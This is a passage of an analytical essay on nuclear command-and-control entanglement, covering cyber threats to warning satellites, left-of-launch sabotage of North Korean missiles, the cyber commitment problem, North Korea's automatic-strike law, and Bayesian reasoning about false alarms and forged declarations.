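Russia could also break into the ground networks that control the satellites instead of attacking the satellites themselves. The Russian experts in *Entanglement* thought their country's nuclear command networks were probably safe from cyberattack because they were isolated, but that the radio channels to satellites, especially warning satellites, were more vulnerable. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) notes that new digital equipment will improve American satellite systems but also open more routes for cyberattack.

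Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* why the victim of such an intrusion may struggle to tell spying from sabotage. Experts need time to work out what malicious software can do, and a crisis may move faster than they can. Even if they proved that the software could only copy data, someone could still install something destructive through the flaw that let it in, until the victim found and fixed that flaw.

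Discovering an intruder in a network also differs from knowing that a spy satellite is overhead. A government that camouflages its mobile missiles usually cannot tell whether the camouflage has worked unless someone attacks the missiles. When it finds an intruder in its C3I, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed. It might fear that the intruder has already located the missiles and that an attack is close.

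Neither side can be sure how far an intrusion extends. Military planners can estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit the building next door, but they need a full map of a target's connections to estimate the chance that malicious software will spread beyond it. They can also rarely test the software on the real network. Software meant for a conventional supply network might therefore reach a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Acton points out that these weapons could connect the two sets of networks.

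After finding an intruder in one system, the victim has to ask how many others the intruder has reached. A lack of further symptoms proves little, because a sophisticated attack may cause none until someone tries to launch a missile. A mistaken belief in a cyberattack is therefore unusually hard to correct. A false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when nothing lands, but a suspicion of hidden sabotage can last indefinitely. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown they caused themselves.

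He doubts that a cyberattack could permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command. He thinks it would at best work as a "pause button", because states have several ways of sending orders and could improvise others given time. But a state may act on its fears even if they are exaggerated. Chinese analysts worry a lot about intrusions into their country's nuclear C3I. Russian opinion is divided, but the scholar Sergey Rogov has called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new conventional threat, because they might paralyse the whole command system.

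A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, concludes that cyber operations have not been escalatory, but warns that more aggressive American policies could change this. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) compares such findings with Chinese and American thinking and practice, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries. That seems right, because the evidence so far comes from much less dangerous conditions. There is no publicly known case in which a nuclear-armed state found an enemy inside its nuclear command network while the two were at war.

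### Viasat and the use of commercial satellites

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, as did households in several other European countries. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept running. The attack did not damage the satellite. In May the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia, and Washington said the aim had been to disrupt Ukrainian military command.

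The damage reached Germany because German wind farms and Ukrainian soldiers were customers of the same network, not because malicious software had escaped from a Ukrainian network. An attack on a service shared by conventional and nuclear forces could harm the nuclear forces in the same way, even if the attacker's software worked exactly as intended.

The case also supports the view that cyberattacks seldom escalate. The attack disrupted services in NATO countries on the first morning of a major war, and NATO did not respond with force. But no nuclear force is known to have depended on KA-SAT. Governments also took more than two months to name the attacker publicly, which would be far too slow for a leader who had lost a warning system.

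In an April 2026 opinion article for the trade publication SpaceNews, *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, Shabbir (2026) notes that states originally built their space-based NC3 as secret, sovereign systems that could survive extreme conditions. In SpaceNews's newsletter, Robitzski (2026) summarises Shabbir's argument that NC3 in space increasingly uses or relies on commercial systems, which puts space infrastructure at risk by blurring the line between civilian and military.

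Public information does not show how much nuclear traffic commercial satellites carry, but the most important American messages seem to be moving onto the dedicated satellites that Wilson and Rumbaugh describe. Companies have a clearer role in supporting work, such as launching satellites, selling images and tracking objects in orbit. Ayala Arboleda, in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, concludes that their involvement is neither stabilising nor destabilising in itself, and that much depends on governance and transparency.

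Commercial services add one danger to Acton's account. The Pentagon says openly that American warning satellites serve nuclear forces, but a Russian or Chinese planner may not know that a company's satellites carry some nuclear traffic under an unpublished contract. In 2022 a Russian diplomat said that commercial satellites used for military purposes could become legitimate targets. Russia might attack such satellites to stop an enemy's drones without knowing that it was also affecting nuclear command.

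On the other hand, spreading nuclear messages over many satellites would make them harder to cut off. Bahney and Péczeli suggest installing small transponders, which would receive and relay nuclear messages, on many satellites that serve other purposes. In the terms of Schneider's network table, this would replace a few hubs with many small shared nodes. Any one attack would do little harm to nuclear command, but an attack on almost any satellite would do some.

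Complete separation works only if the enemy believes in it. If Russia wrongly thought that a nuclear-only satellite also served conventional forces, it might attack the satellite, and the consequences could be worse than if the satellite had been shared. For warning satellites, Bahney and Péczeli propose a solution that an enemy could check, which is to use sensors that are small or very far from Earth. These could detect a missile launch, but their images would be too coarse to be much use for anything else.

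### What governments have threatened

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on the command and warning systems of American or allied nuclear forces. Russia's attack on the satellites would be a clear example. The Biden administration's 2022 review omitted the list. It said that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences, and left other states to judge whether blinding a satellite would count.

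Acton considers the 2018 threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. Bahney and Péczeli agree that a vaguer statement might work better. A government could say that it regards shared warning and communication systems as an integral part of its nuclear forces and would respond to attacks on them accordingly. Senior officials would need to repeat this periodically, since the foreign officers who plan such attacks may not know the systems are shared.

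Russia published its conditions for nuclear use in June 2020. One is an attack on critical government or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The Russian wording is closer to "action against" than "attack", so it could cover a cyber operation. When Vladimir Putin replaced the document in November 2024, he kept this condition and loosened another. The new document allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Previously, the aggression had to threaten the existence of the Russian state.

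The American list of 2018 was based on what an enemy attacked, while the Russian condition depends on the attack's effect. An attack that disabled one warning satellite would have met the American test, but it might not meet the Russian one if the radars still worked. In a crisis, though, Russian leaders would have to judge the effect quickly and with damaged sensors. Both governments described circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons, without committing to use them.

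China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Read literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any conventional or cyber attack on its C3I. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, according to Acton and colleagues, while foreign officials and experts are more doubtful. The pledge does not prevent China from dispersing its nuclear missiles after such an attack, and Washington might misread the dispersal. Trust in the pledge may also add to the danger if Chinese planners come to think that a conventional war cannot turn nuclear by mistake.

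### The case against the theory

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that the danger is exaggerated. They say theories of entanglement rely on a false dilemma, in which a state must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. A state under attack can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, or send its submarines to sea. Firing a nuclear weapon at an enemy that could still retaliate would invite the attack the state feared. They doubt that any serious Western analyst would advise an American president to launch because Russia had flown nuclear-capable bombers near Alaska, and they question why anyone expects Moscow or Beijing to be more reckless.

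Acton can accept much of this. The responses he considers most likely, such as threats, dispersal and deeper conventional strikes, are on or close to Kroenig and Massa's list of alternatives. He argues that these steps would make nuclear use more likely later, when each side had more reason to believe that the other was preparing for it. Kroenig and Massa object, with some justification, that talk of "escalation cycles" is vague. The satellite example explains the first few steps well, but is much less helpful in explaining why a leader would finally order a nuclear strike.

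They also cite historical cases. Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers in the Korean War. India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and struck Pakistan with them in 2019. Neither Moscow nor Islamabad responded with nuclear weapons. In 1991 an American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

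Most of these cases involve dual-capable weapons. Only the Iraqi case involves an attack on command systems, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that Iraq is an imperfect comparison and that nuclear powers have never fought a large war against each other. Bahney and Péczeli cite Kroenig and Massa and agree that dual-capable weapons pose little danger, but they side with Acton on shared C3I, which they expect to be the main source of miscalculation.

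A closer test came in May 2024, after Kroenig and Massa wrote, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Ukraine reportedly attacked another near Orsk. American officials told The Washington Post they were concerned that Russia might think its ability to detect a nuclear attack was in danger. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This supports the sceptics, since an enemy with Western support had attacked nuclear warning systems during a war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to see the drones as the start of a nuclear strike. Moscow would have found the same damage by American missiles much more alarming.

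Kroenig and Massa argue that sharing systems may prevent war. An attacker would have more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, and leaders may avoid attacking shared systems if they believe that doing so could start a nuclear war. Zhao and Li write that China did not mix its nuclear and conventional forces to gain this protection, but is now reluctant to separate them because the mixing may protect its conventional missiles.

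Sharing can deter an attack in this way only if an attack might really lead to nuclear war, so it can't provide the benefit without the danger. Suppose that sharing cuts the chance of an attack on a satellite from 50% to 20%, but raises the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use from 1% to 4%. The overall risk of nuclear use then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. If sharing cut the chance of attack to 10% instead, the overall risk would fall to 0.4%. Nobody knows the real figures. Some Chinese experts favour striking American warning satellites, which suggests that the deterrent effect has limits.

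Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States can keep targeting its adversaries' shared systems with little fear of nuclear escalation. Acton's most pointed argument against this view came before their paper, when he and his colleagues wrote that governments that believe inadvertent escalation is unlikely make it more likely, because they take fewer precautions in peacetime and read ambiguous events in the worst light during a war. American planners who followed Kroenig and Massa's advice would probably carry out more incidental attacks.

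By Acton's reasoning, one of Kroenig and Massa's proposals would still help. They want Washington to tell its adversaries in advance that it will treat shared systems as targets in a major conventional war. A Russian officer who had heard this would more quickly suspect a conventional motive when a satellite went silent. But the announcement could lead Russia and China to put their nuclear forces on higher alert as soon as any conventional war began.

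## Disabling missiles before launch

A state may weaken a rival's nuclear forces incidentally, while attacking something else, or it may deliberately try to disable the rival's nuclear missiles before they can be fired. American officials call the deliberate approach "left of launch" because it comes before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. Traditional missile defences try to hit a missile in flight.

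Disabling missiles before launch can mean bombing a silo as well as using cyber or electronic attacks. Unlike bombing, secretly disabling a missile may leave its owner still relying on it. Strategists class both kinds of attack as counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them.

The idea dates from the Cold War. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes an American programme called CANOPY WING. The Warsaw Pact learned about it when an East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents. Its reported aims included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The details remain sketchy, and no public evidence shows that any of it would have worked.

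### The cost of interceptors

On 5 November 2014 the heads of the US Navy and Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, wrote to the defence secretary that the Pentagon's missile defence strategy was "unsustainable". Regional commanders had been asking for about 44 missile-defence ships a year and would soon ask for 77, according to USNI News' *Navy Officials* (2015). Admiral Bill Gortney, then commander of NORAD, told Congress that "shooting a rocket down with a rocket" was very expensive, and he wanted ways to keep missiles "on the rail". Karako's *The Missile Defeat Review in Context* quotes Greenert and Odierno's proposal for a cheaper mix that included left-of-launch methods, which stop missiles before they are fired. The defence secretary's reply disappointed the chairman of the House subcommittee on strategic forces, who thought it supported the existing strategy.

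The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017) reported that Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes against North Korea's missile tests. George W. Bush had earlier expanded a sabotage programme to plant defects in the parts that North Korea bought abroad. Interceptors based in Alaska and California had failed in 56% of their flight tests, under near-perfect conditions. At that rate, four interceptors fired at one warhead would all miss about one time in ten, if each shot were independent.

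### North Korea's failed tests

After Obama's decision, many North Korean missiles exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. The New York Times's strongest evidence of sabotage was the 88% failure rate in flight tests of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. Advocates of the programme told the newspaper that it had delayed a North Korean ICBM by several years. The newspaper also quoted doubters, and withheld details of the methods after talks with American officials.

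Several missile specialists thought that ordinary failure explained North Korea's launch record. Lewis (2017), in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, used a colleague's database of every North Korean launch. Of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014, 51 had succeeded. Most of the 15 failures involved four designs that North Korea had never tested before, while the older missiles it planned to use against American forces in South Korea and Japan worked well. New missiles often fail. Nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone failed, though its engineers later considered it reliable.

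The failure rate of North Korea's Musudan missile looks less unusual when compared with those of early American missiles. According to 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), the Musudan failed seven of its eight tests in 2016, and the Atlas, America's first ICBM, failed five of its first seven. A new missile with a 70% chance of failing each test has about a one in four chance of failing at least seven of eight, even without sabotage.

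The Musudan also had problems of its own. According to the think tank CSIS, North Korea gave it to operational units in the early 2000s without testing it. A proper investigation of a failed launch can take months, as the Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing* points out, but Kim Jong Un demanded new tests almost immediately.

The failures also did not look like sabotage, because several missiles exploded soon after launch. A saboteur would want a missile to fail far from the cameras, so that engineers could not work out what had happened. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, add that the Musudan probably used a mechanical guidance system from the 1960s, with no software to alter. They wonder whether officials leaked the sabotage story to influence Donald Trump's review of North Korea policy or to make Pyongyang paranoid.

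These arguments count against the claim that hackers brought down particular missiles, but they do not rule out quieter sabotage. 38 North expected a successful operation to appear as unexplained delays on the ground, or as tests that North Korea wrongly believed had gone well. Outsiders could not tell such sabotage from slow engineering. 38 North noted that one North Korean ICBM went four years between its first public appearance and its first successful ground test.

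Whatever the United States did, it did not stop North Korea's missile programme. The country first tested an ICBM in July 2017, four months after the newspaper's story, and the Pentagon has since acknowledged that North Korea has tested missiles able to reach the United States (U.S. Army's *DOD official describes missile defense strategy*).

Kim reportedly ordered an investigation in late 2016 into whether the Americans were interfering with his launches. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the discovery of such sabotage "foiled prevention". It confirms to the target that its enemy fears the weapon and suggests that the enemy is unwilling to bomb. Both give the target reason to build the weapon faster, and the target will also improve its defences before the next crisis.

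The political scientist Amy Zegart told The New York Times that she understood the urgency of the threat but that in 30 years "we may decide it was a very, very dangerous thing to do". One worry was that Russia and China would feel free to do the same to American missiles.

### From North Korea to Russia and China

In June 2019 the United States conducted cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems to stop Iran from launching missiles at American forces in the region, according to Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019). Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the operation carried far less risk than a similar one against a nuclear state would.

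The Pentagon's Missile Defense Review, published that January, had made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence planning. It limited such attacks to a conflict "with a rogue state, or within a region". The politics site Good Authority pointed out that a regional conflict could involve Russia or China, and that one country's pre-emptive defence may look to another like a first strike.

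Donald Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. It gave the defence secretary 60 days to submit plans for a missile shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", including means "to defeat missile attacks prior to launch". Until then, according to the order, official policy on defending the American homeland had aimed only to counter rogue states and accidental or unauthorised launches. The administration later renamed the project Golden Dome.

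Left-of-launch attacks and interceptors are more threatening together than either is alone. Suppose a cyberattack stops 90% of an enemy's missiles, and the defender fires four interceptors at each remaining missile, with the test success rate given above. A state with 20 missiles would have two left, and the chance that at least one got through would be about 19%. A state with 300 would have 30 left, of which about three would get through. Firing four interceptors at each of those 30 would also take 120 interceptors, nearly twice the 64 the Pentagon planned for in 2019. The combination therefore threatens a small arsenal much more than a large one. Under the same order, the United States would guarantee its own secure second strike, the capability a state with 20 missiles would fear losing.

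The order told officials to plan a pre-launch capability, but it does not show that the United States has one. If Golden Dome includes a working exploit against Russian or Chinese missiles, the Pentagon would have to keep it secret. As of late 2026, outsiders and most officials in Moscow and Beijing therefore cannot judge from the programme's stated aims whether the United States could disable either country's missiles before launch.

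### A weapon that its owner cannot show

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this secrecy could itself lead to war. They reason that nuclear weapons, unlike most weapons, stay almost as effective after a state shows them off. An enemy can prepare for a tank division once it knows where the division is, but it cannot reliably stop an ICBM even if it knows all about it. The Soviet Union, which hid most things, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Each side could see how much damage a war would do, so they largely agreed about the balance of power and had good reason to settle their disputes.

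A cyber exploit loses its value when its owner reveals it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the flaws it used were patched within weeks of its discovery. A threat detailed enough to be convincing also shows the target what to fix, but the target cannot distinguish a vague threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that exploits are more useful for winning a war than for deterring one.

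A state that has secretly disabled its rival's missiles knows that it would win, but it cannot use this knowledge to obtain concessions. The rival still believes its missiles work, so it stands firm when it should yield. Japan faced a similar problem in 1941. It could not have frightened the United States by describing its plan to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Americans would have moved the fleet.

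Suppose states A and B are disputing territory worth 100 points to each, and each would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. Any division of the territory is then better for both than fighting. B insists on keeping 80 points' worth of the territory, and A accepts the remaining 20.

Suppose A has a secret exploit with a 95% chance of disabling all of B's missiles. If it works, A wins the whole territory but loses 10 points in the fighting, for a net gain of 90. If it fails, A loses 1,000. On average, fighting is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5 points to A, so A would rather fight than accept 20. B doesn't know about the exploit, so it sees no reason to offer more.

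A deal that gave A 40 would be better for both than war, and B would accept it if it knew what A knew. But if A demonstrates the exploit, B will repair the flaw and go back to offering 20. So they go to war even though both governments are thinking clearly and neither wants to fight for its own sake.

The example depends heavily on B suspecting nothing. If losing a war would leave B 1,000 points worse off, B should offer 40 instead of 20 as soon as it thinks there is a 2% chance that A holds such an exploit. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will gradually come to suspect that someone has compromised their weapons, and that this may make them more careful. But they expect the states that are actually compromised to underestimate the problem. A government that made concessions at every 2% suspicion would also be easy to bluff, since A could get 40 points without having an exploit.

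Most writers on the subject have worried about the opposite case, in which the target discovers the intrusion and fires before it loses its weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is possible but that the discovery could also persuade a government to compromise, because it now knows how weak its position is. They set out what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether there is an intrusion and what the target finds:

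| | No intrusion has happened | An intrusion has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Target finds nothing** | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the two sides disagree about who would win |
| **Target finds signs of an intrusion and cannot fix the problem** | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire first | The attacker can briefly force concessions, or the target may fire first |
| **Target finds signs of an intrusion and believes it has fixed the problem** | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

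The left-hand column includes false alarms, which an adversary might cause on purpose. The concessions in the middle row may not last, because the target can break the deal once it repairs its systems.

Lindsay's 2019 paper lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, from accidental launches to attacks blamed on the wrong state. He judges the commitment problem the most dangerous. Most of the others require panic, misperception or a malfunction, and leaders who considered the costs soberly would usually prevent them. In the commitment problem, leaders can weigh the costs correctly on the information they have and still choose war. Lindsay stresses that all 21 are very unlikely, and he accepts that one can doubt whether anyone could carry out the disarming attack that the commitment problem requires.

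*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offers a formal model as a first step. It begins, as Gartzke and Lindsay do, with the game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will swerve. No historical case fits the theory, since no nuclear state is known to have gone to war because it had secretly disabled a rival's arsenal.

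### Which pairs of states are most at risk

By this reasoning, the most dangerous pair is a state highly skilled in cyber operations and a weaker one with a small arsenal. Gartzke and Lindsay's main example is the United States and North Korea. The United States is more likely to get into North Korea's systems, North Korea is less likely to notice, and there are few missiles to disable. North Korea is also willing to take great risks in a crisis because it believes its weapons protect it.

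Two highly skilled states are safer. If B defends its networks so well that A's exploit has only an 80% chance of working, fighting is worth −128 points to A, so A will accept the 20 it is offered. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore expect deterrence to hold best between countries like the United States and Russia. But skilled defenders are also more likely to catch an intruder, and an intrusion leaves them more hostile even after they repair it.

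Equal skill helps less if both sides succeed. Before either side had an exploit, every division was better than fighting. If A and B each held a 95% exploit against the other and neither knew about the other's, each would insist on at least 35.5 points and expect the other to back down. They could still agree on an even split, but any division that gave either side less than 35.5 would lead to war.

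The United States and China fall between these cases. American intruders might get in, but China has a reasonable chance of detecting them, and it may then be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. India and Pakistan are more evenly matched, and perhaps neither could disable the other's weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay think a crisis between the two countries would be dangerous mainly for other reasons, such as the short time their leaders would have to decide.

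### Whether a disarming exploit is realistic

The analysis so far assumes that A can trust its exploit, but Lindsay gives good reasons for doubt. Engineers can test a nuclear weapon on a range or simulate it precisely, but nearly every cyber operation requires custom work for one target and a great deal of intelligence about it. The target's systems also begin to change once a war starts, as equipment breaks and the owner switches to reserve modes. Failure would be so damaging that even a small doubt can change A's decision. If A's exploit is 90% reliable instead of 95%, fighting is worth −19 points, and A takes B's offer.

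This objection is strong if A knows how unreliable its exploit is, but A may be overconfident, and Lindsay lists overconfidence among his 21 pathways. An agency that has spent years on an exploit may overstate its reliability to a president, and few people will have the clearance to check the claim.

AI makes exploits easier to write but also shortens their useful life. Having more exploits might weaken the commitment problem, because a state with a dozen could reveal one to prove its skill and keep the other eleven. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for a similar case, in which a state could reveal implants that the target cannot remove quickly and demand concessions. B would then know that it should yield, but it would also know that more of its missiles might fail at any moment. That puts it in the middle row of the table, where it might fire first.

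Submarines are a stronger obstacle. Suppose that A's exploit works as planned on land, but there is a 10% chance that one of B's submarines retaliates and A loses 1,000 points. A's expected value from fighting is then about −60 points, even if the exploit is 95% reliable. An attacker could try to cut the submarines' communications, but some crews may have instructions for that case, as British crews do. Submarines give strong protection to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but much less to North Korea and Pakistan, which rely mainly on land-based missiles and aircraft.

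AI-written exploits do little to help an attacker find submarines, because that depends mostly on sensors in and above the sea. AI might help analysts pick out a submarine's faint traces in the data from those sensors. This would also endanger the submarine, but its owner could suspect the threat more easily than a cyber intrusion, because it could see its rival building the sensors. The radio stations and shore networks that serve submarines are more exposed to hackers than the submarines themselves.

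A target that suspects sabotage can also react before any crisis by adding backup links, using several kinds of equipment so that one flaw does not affect them all, and checking its systems more often. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend backup links and varied equipment, and suggest that states find a way to advertise their backups, since a rival that knows about them has less reason to trust its exploit. Redundancy costs money, though, and gives operators more information to reconcile.

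The cheaper reaction is to loosen controls so that crews can fire the weapons even if the leader's orders do not get through, but this makes accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. A cyberattack meant to keep North Korean missiles on the ground could count as such an attack, although the law does not mention hacking and the country's leaders may have been thinking mainly of an attempt to kill Kim Jong Un.

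AI probably makes governments more tempted to loosen control over their nuclear weapons. As AI-assisted break-ins become more common, more governments will find intruders in systems close to their nuclear forces and wonder what else they have missed. Governments with good engineers can use AI to search their own code and replace what they cannot trust. A poor state with a small arsenal and old equipment may find it easier to delegate launch authority to its commanders, which it can do quickly.

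## Whether these threats make it rational to launch early

A state that doubts its command network can prepare to fire sooner by delegating launch authority. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a 2026 collection of essays in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that threatened states may also adopt launch on warning or rely more on preemption. Whether any of these steps is rational depends on how likely an attack is, and on how likely it would have to be for the state to expect smaller losses from firing than from waiting.

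### Four ways to be early

Preemption is a first strike by leaders who believe an enemy attack is imminent. The enemy has not yet launched any missiles, so these leaders are acting on a forecast, which a forged declaration of war or the discovery of a cyber intrusion could change.

Launch under attack comes later than preemption, after sensors have reported missiles in flight. To provoke it, a deceiver would have to fool the sensors or the people who read them, which is harder than broadcasting a fake speech. Launch under attack also achieves less than preemption, because it cannot destroy missiles already launched.

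Predelegating launch authority changes who may fire but need not make anyone fire sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. A commander who has it could wait until bombs had fallen. But he could also act on a false report that the leader never heard about, and he would probably know less than the leader about events elsewhere.

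Automatic retaliation commits a state to fire under a fixed plan if certain conditions arise. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communication link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

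Perimeter was only partly automatic, and it was meant to launch after an attack had landed. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to act on a doubtful warning, because the country could retaliate even if they waited and were killed. Cutting the link to the leadership would not have triggered it unless there were also signs of an explosion.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can also make a nuclear threat more believable, since fear of a war's consequences would not stop a computer from carrying it out. They stress that this is no reason to adopt automation. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers adds that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

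### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea's law of September 2022, which calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, also provides for preemption. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions for nuclear use. Three cover attacks that have happened or are imminent: an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, a nuclear or conventional strike on the leadership or the nuclear command, and a lethal attack on important strategic targets. Another allows nuclear use to take "the initiative in war". Russia's doctrine also provides for nuclear responses to some conventional attacks, but NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, points out that North Korea, unlike Russia, declares that it will act before such an attack arrives.

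The automatic strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a message to the United States and South Korea that killing Kim Jong Un would not neutralise his weapons. Both countries have rehearsed strikes on the North Korean leadership.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares ways Kim could ensure a nuclear launch if he were unable to order one himself. He could name a line of successors, but an heir might become a rival. He could give his generals conditional authority to launch, but he replaces them often and does not seem to trust them. North Korean law comes closest to a third option, an order prepared in advance to launch available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. However, a body of officials appointed by Kim also assists him from decision to execution,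 and it is unclear how their role fits with a fixed plan. The analysts also question whether the arrangement would survive the stress of war. If Kim came to share that doubt, they think "use or lose" pressure could dominate his thinking in a crisis.

A deceiver could exploit the law's trigger. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion, but an intrusion or a false report might be enough to set off the North Korean plan. The clause leaves open who would judge that the command system was in danger.

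The law may be less of a change than it looks. Panda (2022), in *North Korea's New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization*, concluded that the law widened the circumstances for nuclear use without fundamentally changing North Korea's strategy. A government that wants to deter an attack also has good reason to exaggerate its readiness to fire. Chad O'Carroll, founder of the North Korea news site NK News, guessed in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* that the vague conditions were meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a wider range of actions.

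North Korea has since strengthened Kim's legal position. In November 2026 it published a constitution that its parliament had revised in March, and the text confirmed earlier reports that his powers had grown (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists his authority over the nuclear forces among the changes. South Korean intelligence claims that the constitution now also requires automatic retaliation, according to IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*. That would mainly add legal weight to the 2022 rule rather than change policy.

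North Korea's arsenal has probably changed more than its doctrine. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and can make material for another 7 to 18 a year. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, so Kim should have less reason to fire early, unless every launch order still depends on him.

### The case for firing first, premise by premise

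In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider describes pessimists who think that a state with a vulnerable command network may strike first because it no longer trusts its ability to retaliate or its own information about events. She adds that a new nuclear state such as North Korea might need little prompting to do so. The argument has four steps, and each is open to an objection.

1. *Command may fail.* An intruder may already be inside the network, and nobody can prove otherwise. But this is true of every network at all times. A leader needs to know how likely a failure is, how long it would last and whether orders could take another route. Acton, for one, expects a cyberattack to pause nuclear command at most.
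2. *The enemy knows it.* If the enemy has found the flaw, it may plan to use it. But knowing about a flaw is different from having an exploit that will work on the chosen day, and an enemy that has one may have no wish to attack. It would also have to believe that almost nothing would survive to hit back.
3. *Waiting risks losing the ability to respond.* How large this risk is depends on the forces. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, note that all nuclear powers recognise the value of a secure second strike and have built systems to provide one. A state with submarines at sea risks little by waiting. One with a few missiles at known sites risks much more, although it could still disperse them without firing.
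4. *Striking now is better.* The earlier steps establish only that waiting is risky. A first strike against an enemy that can retaliate makes a disaster nearly certain, while waiting leads to one only if the enemy attacks. If the worry is that orders will not get through, a government could also arrange in advance for retaliation without them, which does not require anyone to fire first.

The objections to the first three steps are matters of degree, so they could fail in a particular case. The fourth step always requires comparing two losses, and the result depends on the chance that an attack is really coming.

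### How far a warning should move a leader

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if no attack is coming)

Suppose a leader initially thinks the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. Then a sensor raises an alarm that is 50 times more likely when there is an attack than when there isn't. The odds become 50 to 999, which is a chance of about 4.8%. Even with such a good sensor, most alarms will be false because attacks are so rare.

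Next, a video appears in which the rival's leader declares war. Suppose a genuine declaration would accompany half of all real attacks but only one in 1,000 false alarms. The video is then 500 times more likely if an attack is coming, and the chance of an attack rises to 96%.

If someone would release a fake declaration during one in ten false alarms, the video is only about five times more likely to appear when an attack is coming than when the alarm is false. The chance of an attack then falls to 20%, even though the leader has seen the same alarm and the same video as in the case without forgery.

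The leader has to discount a genuine message just as heavily, because he cannot tell it from a fake. Even if the rival really has declared war, he still puts the chance of an attack at only 20%. Allowing for forgery therefore makes him harder to provoke, but also harder to reassure. Suppose the rival then posts a genuine video saying that no attack is coming. If nobody could have forged it, and such a video were 500 times likelier when no attack was coming than when one was, the leader's estimate would fall from 20% to 0.05%. If an attacker might have faked it to lull him, and it is therefore only five times likelier, the estimate falls only to 4.8%.

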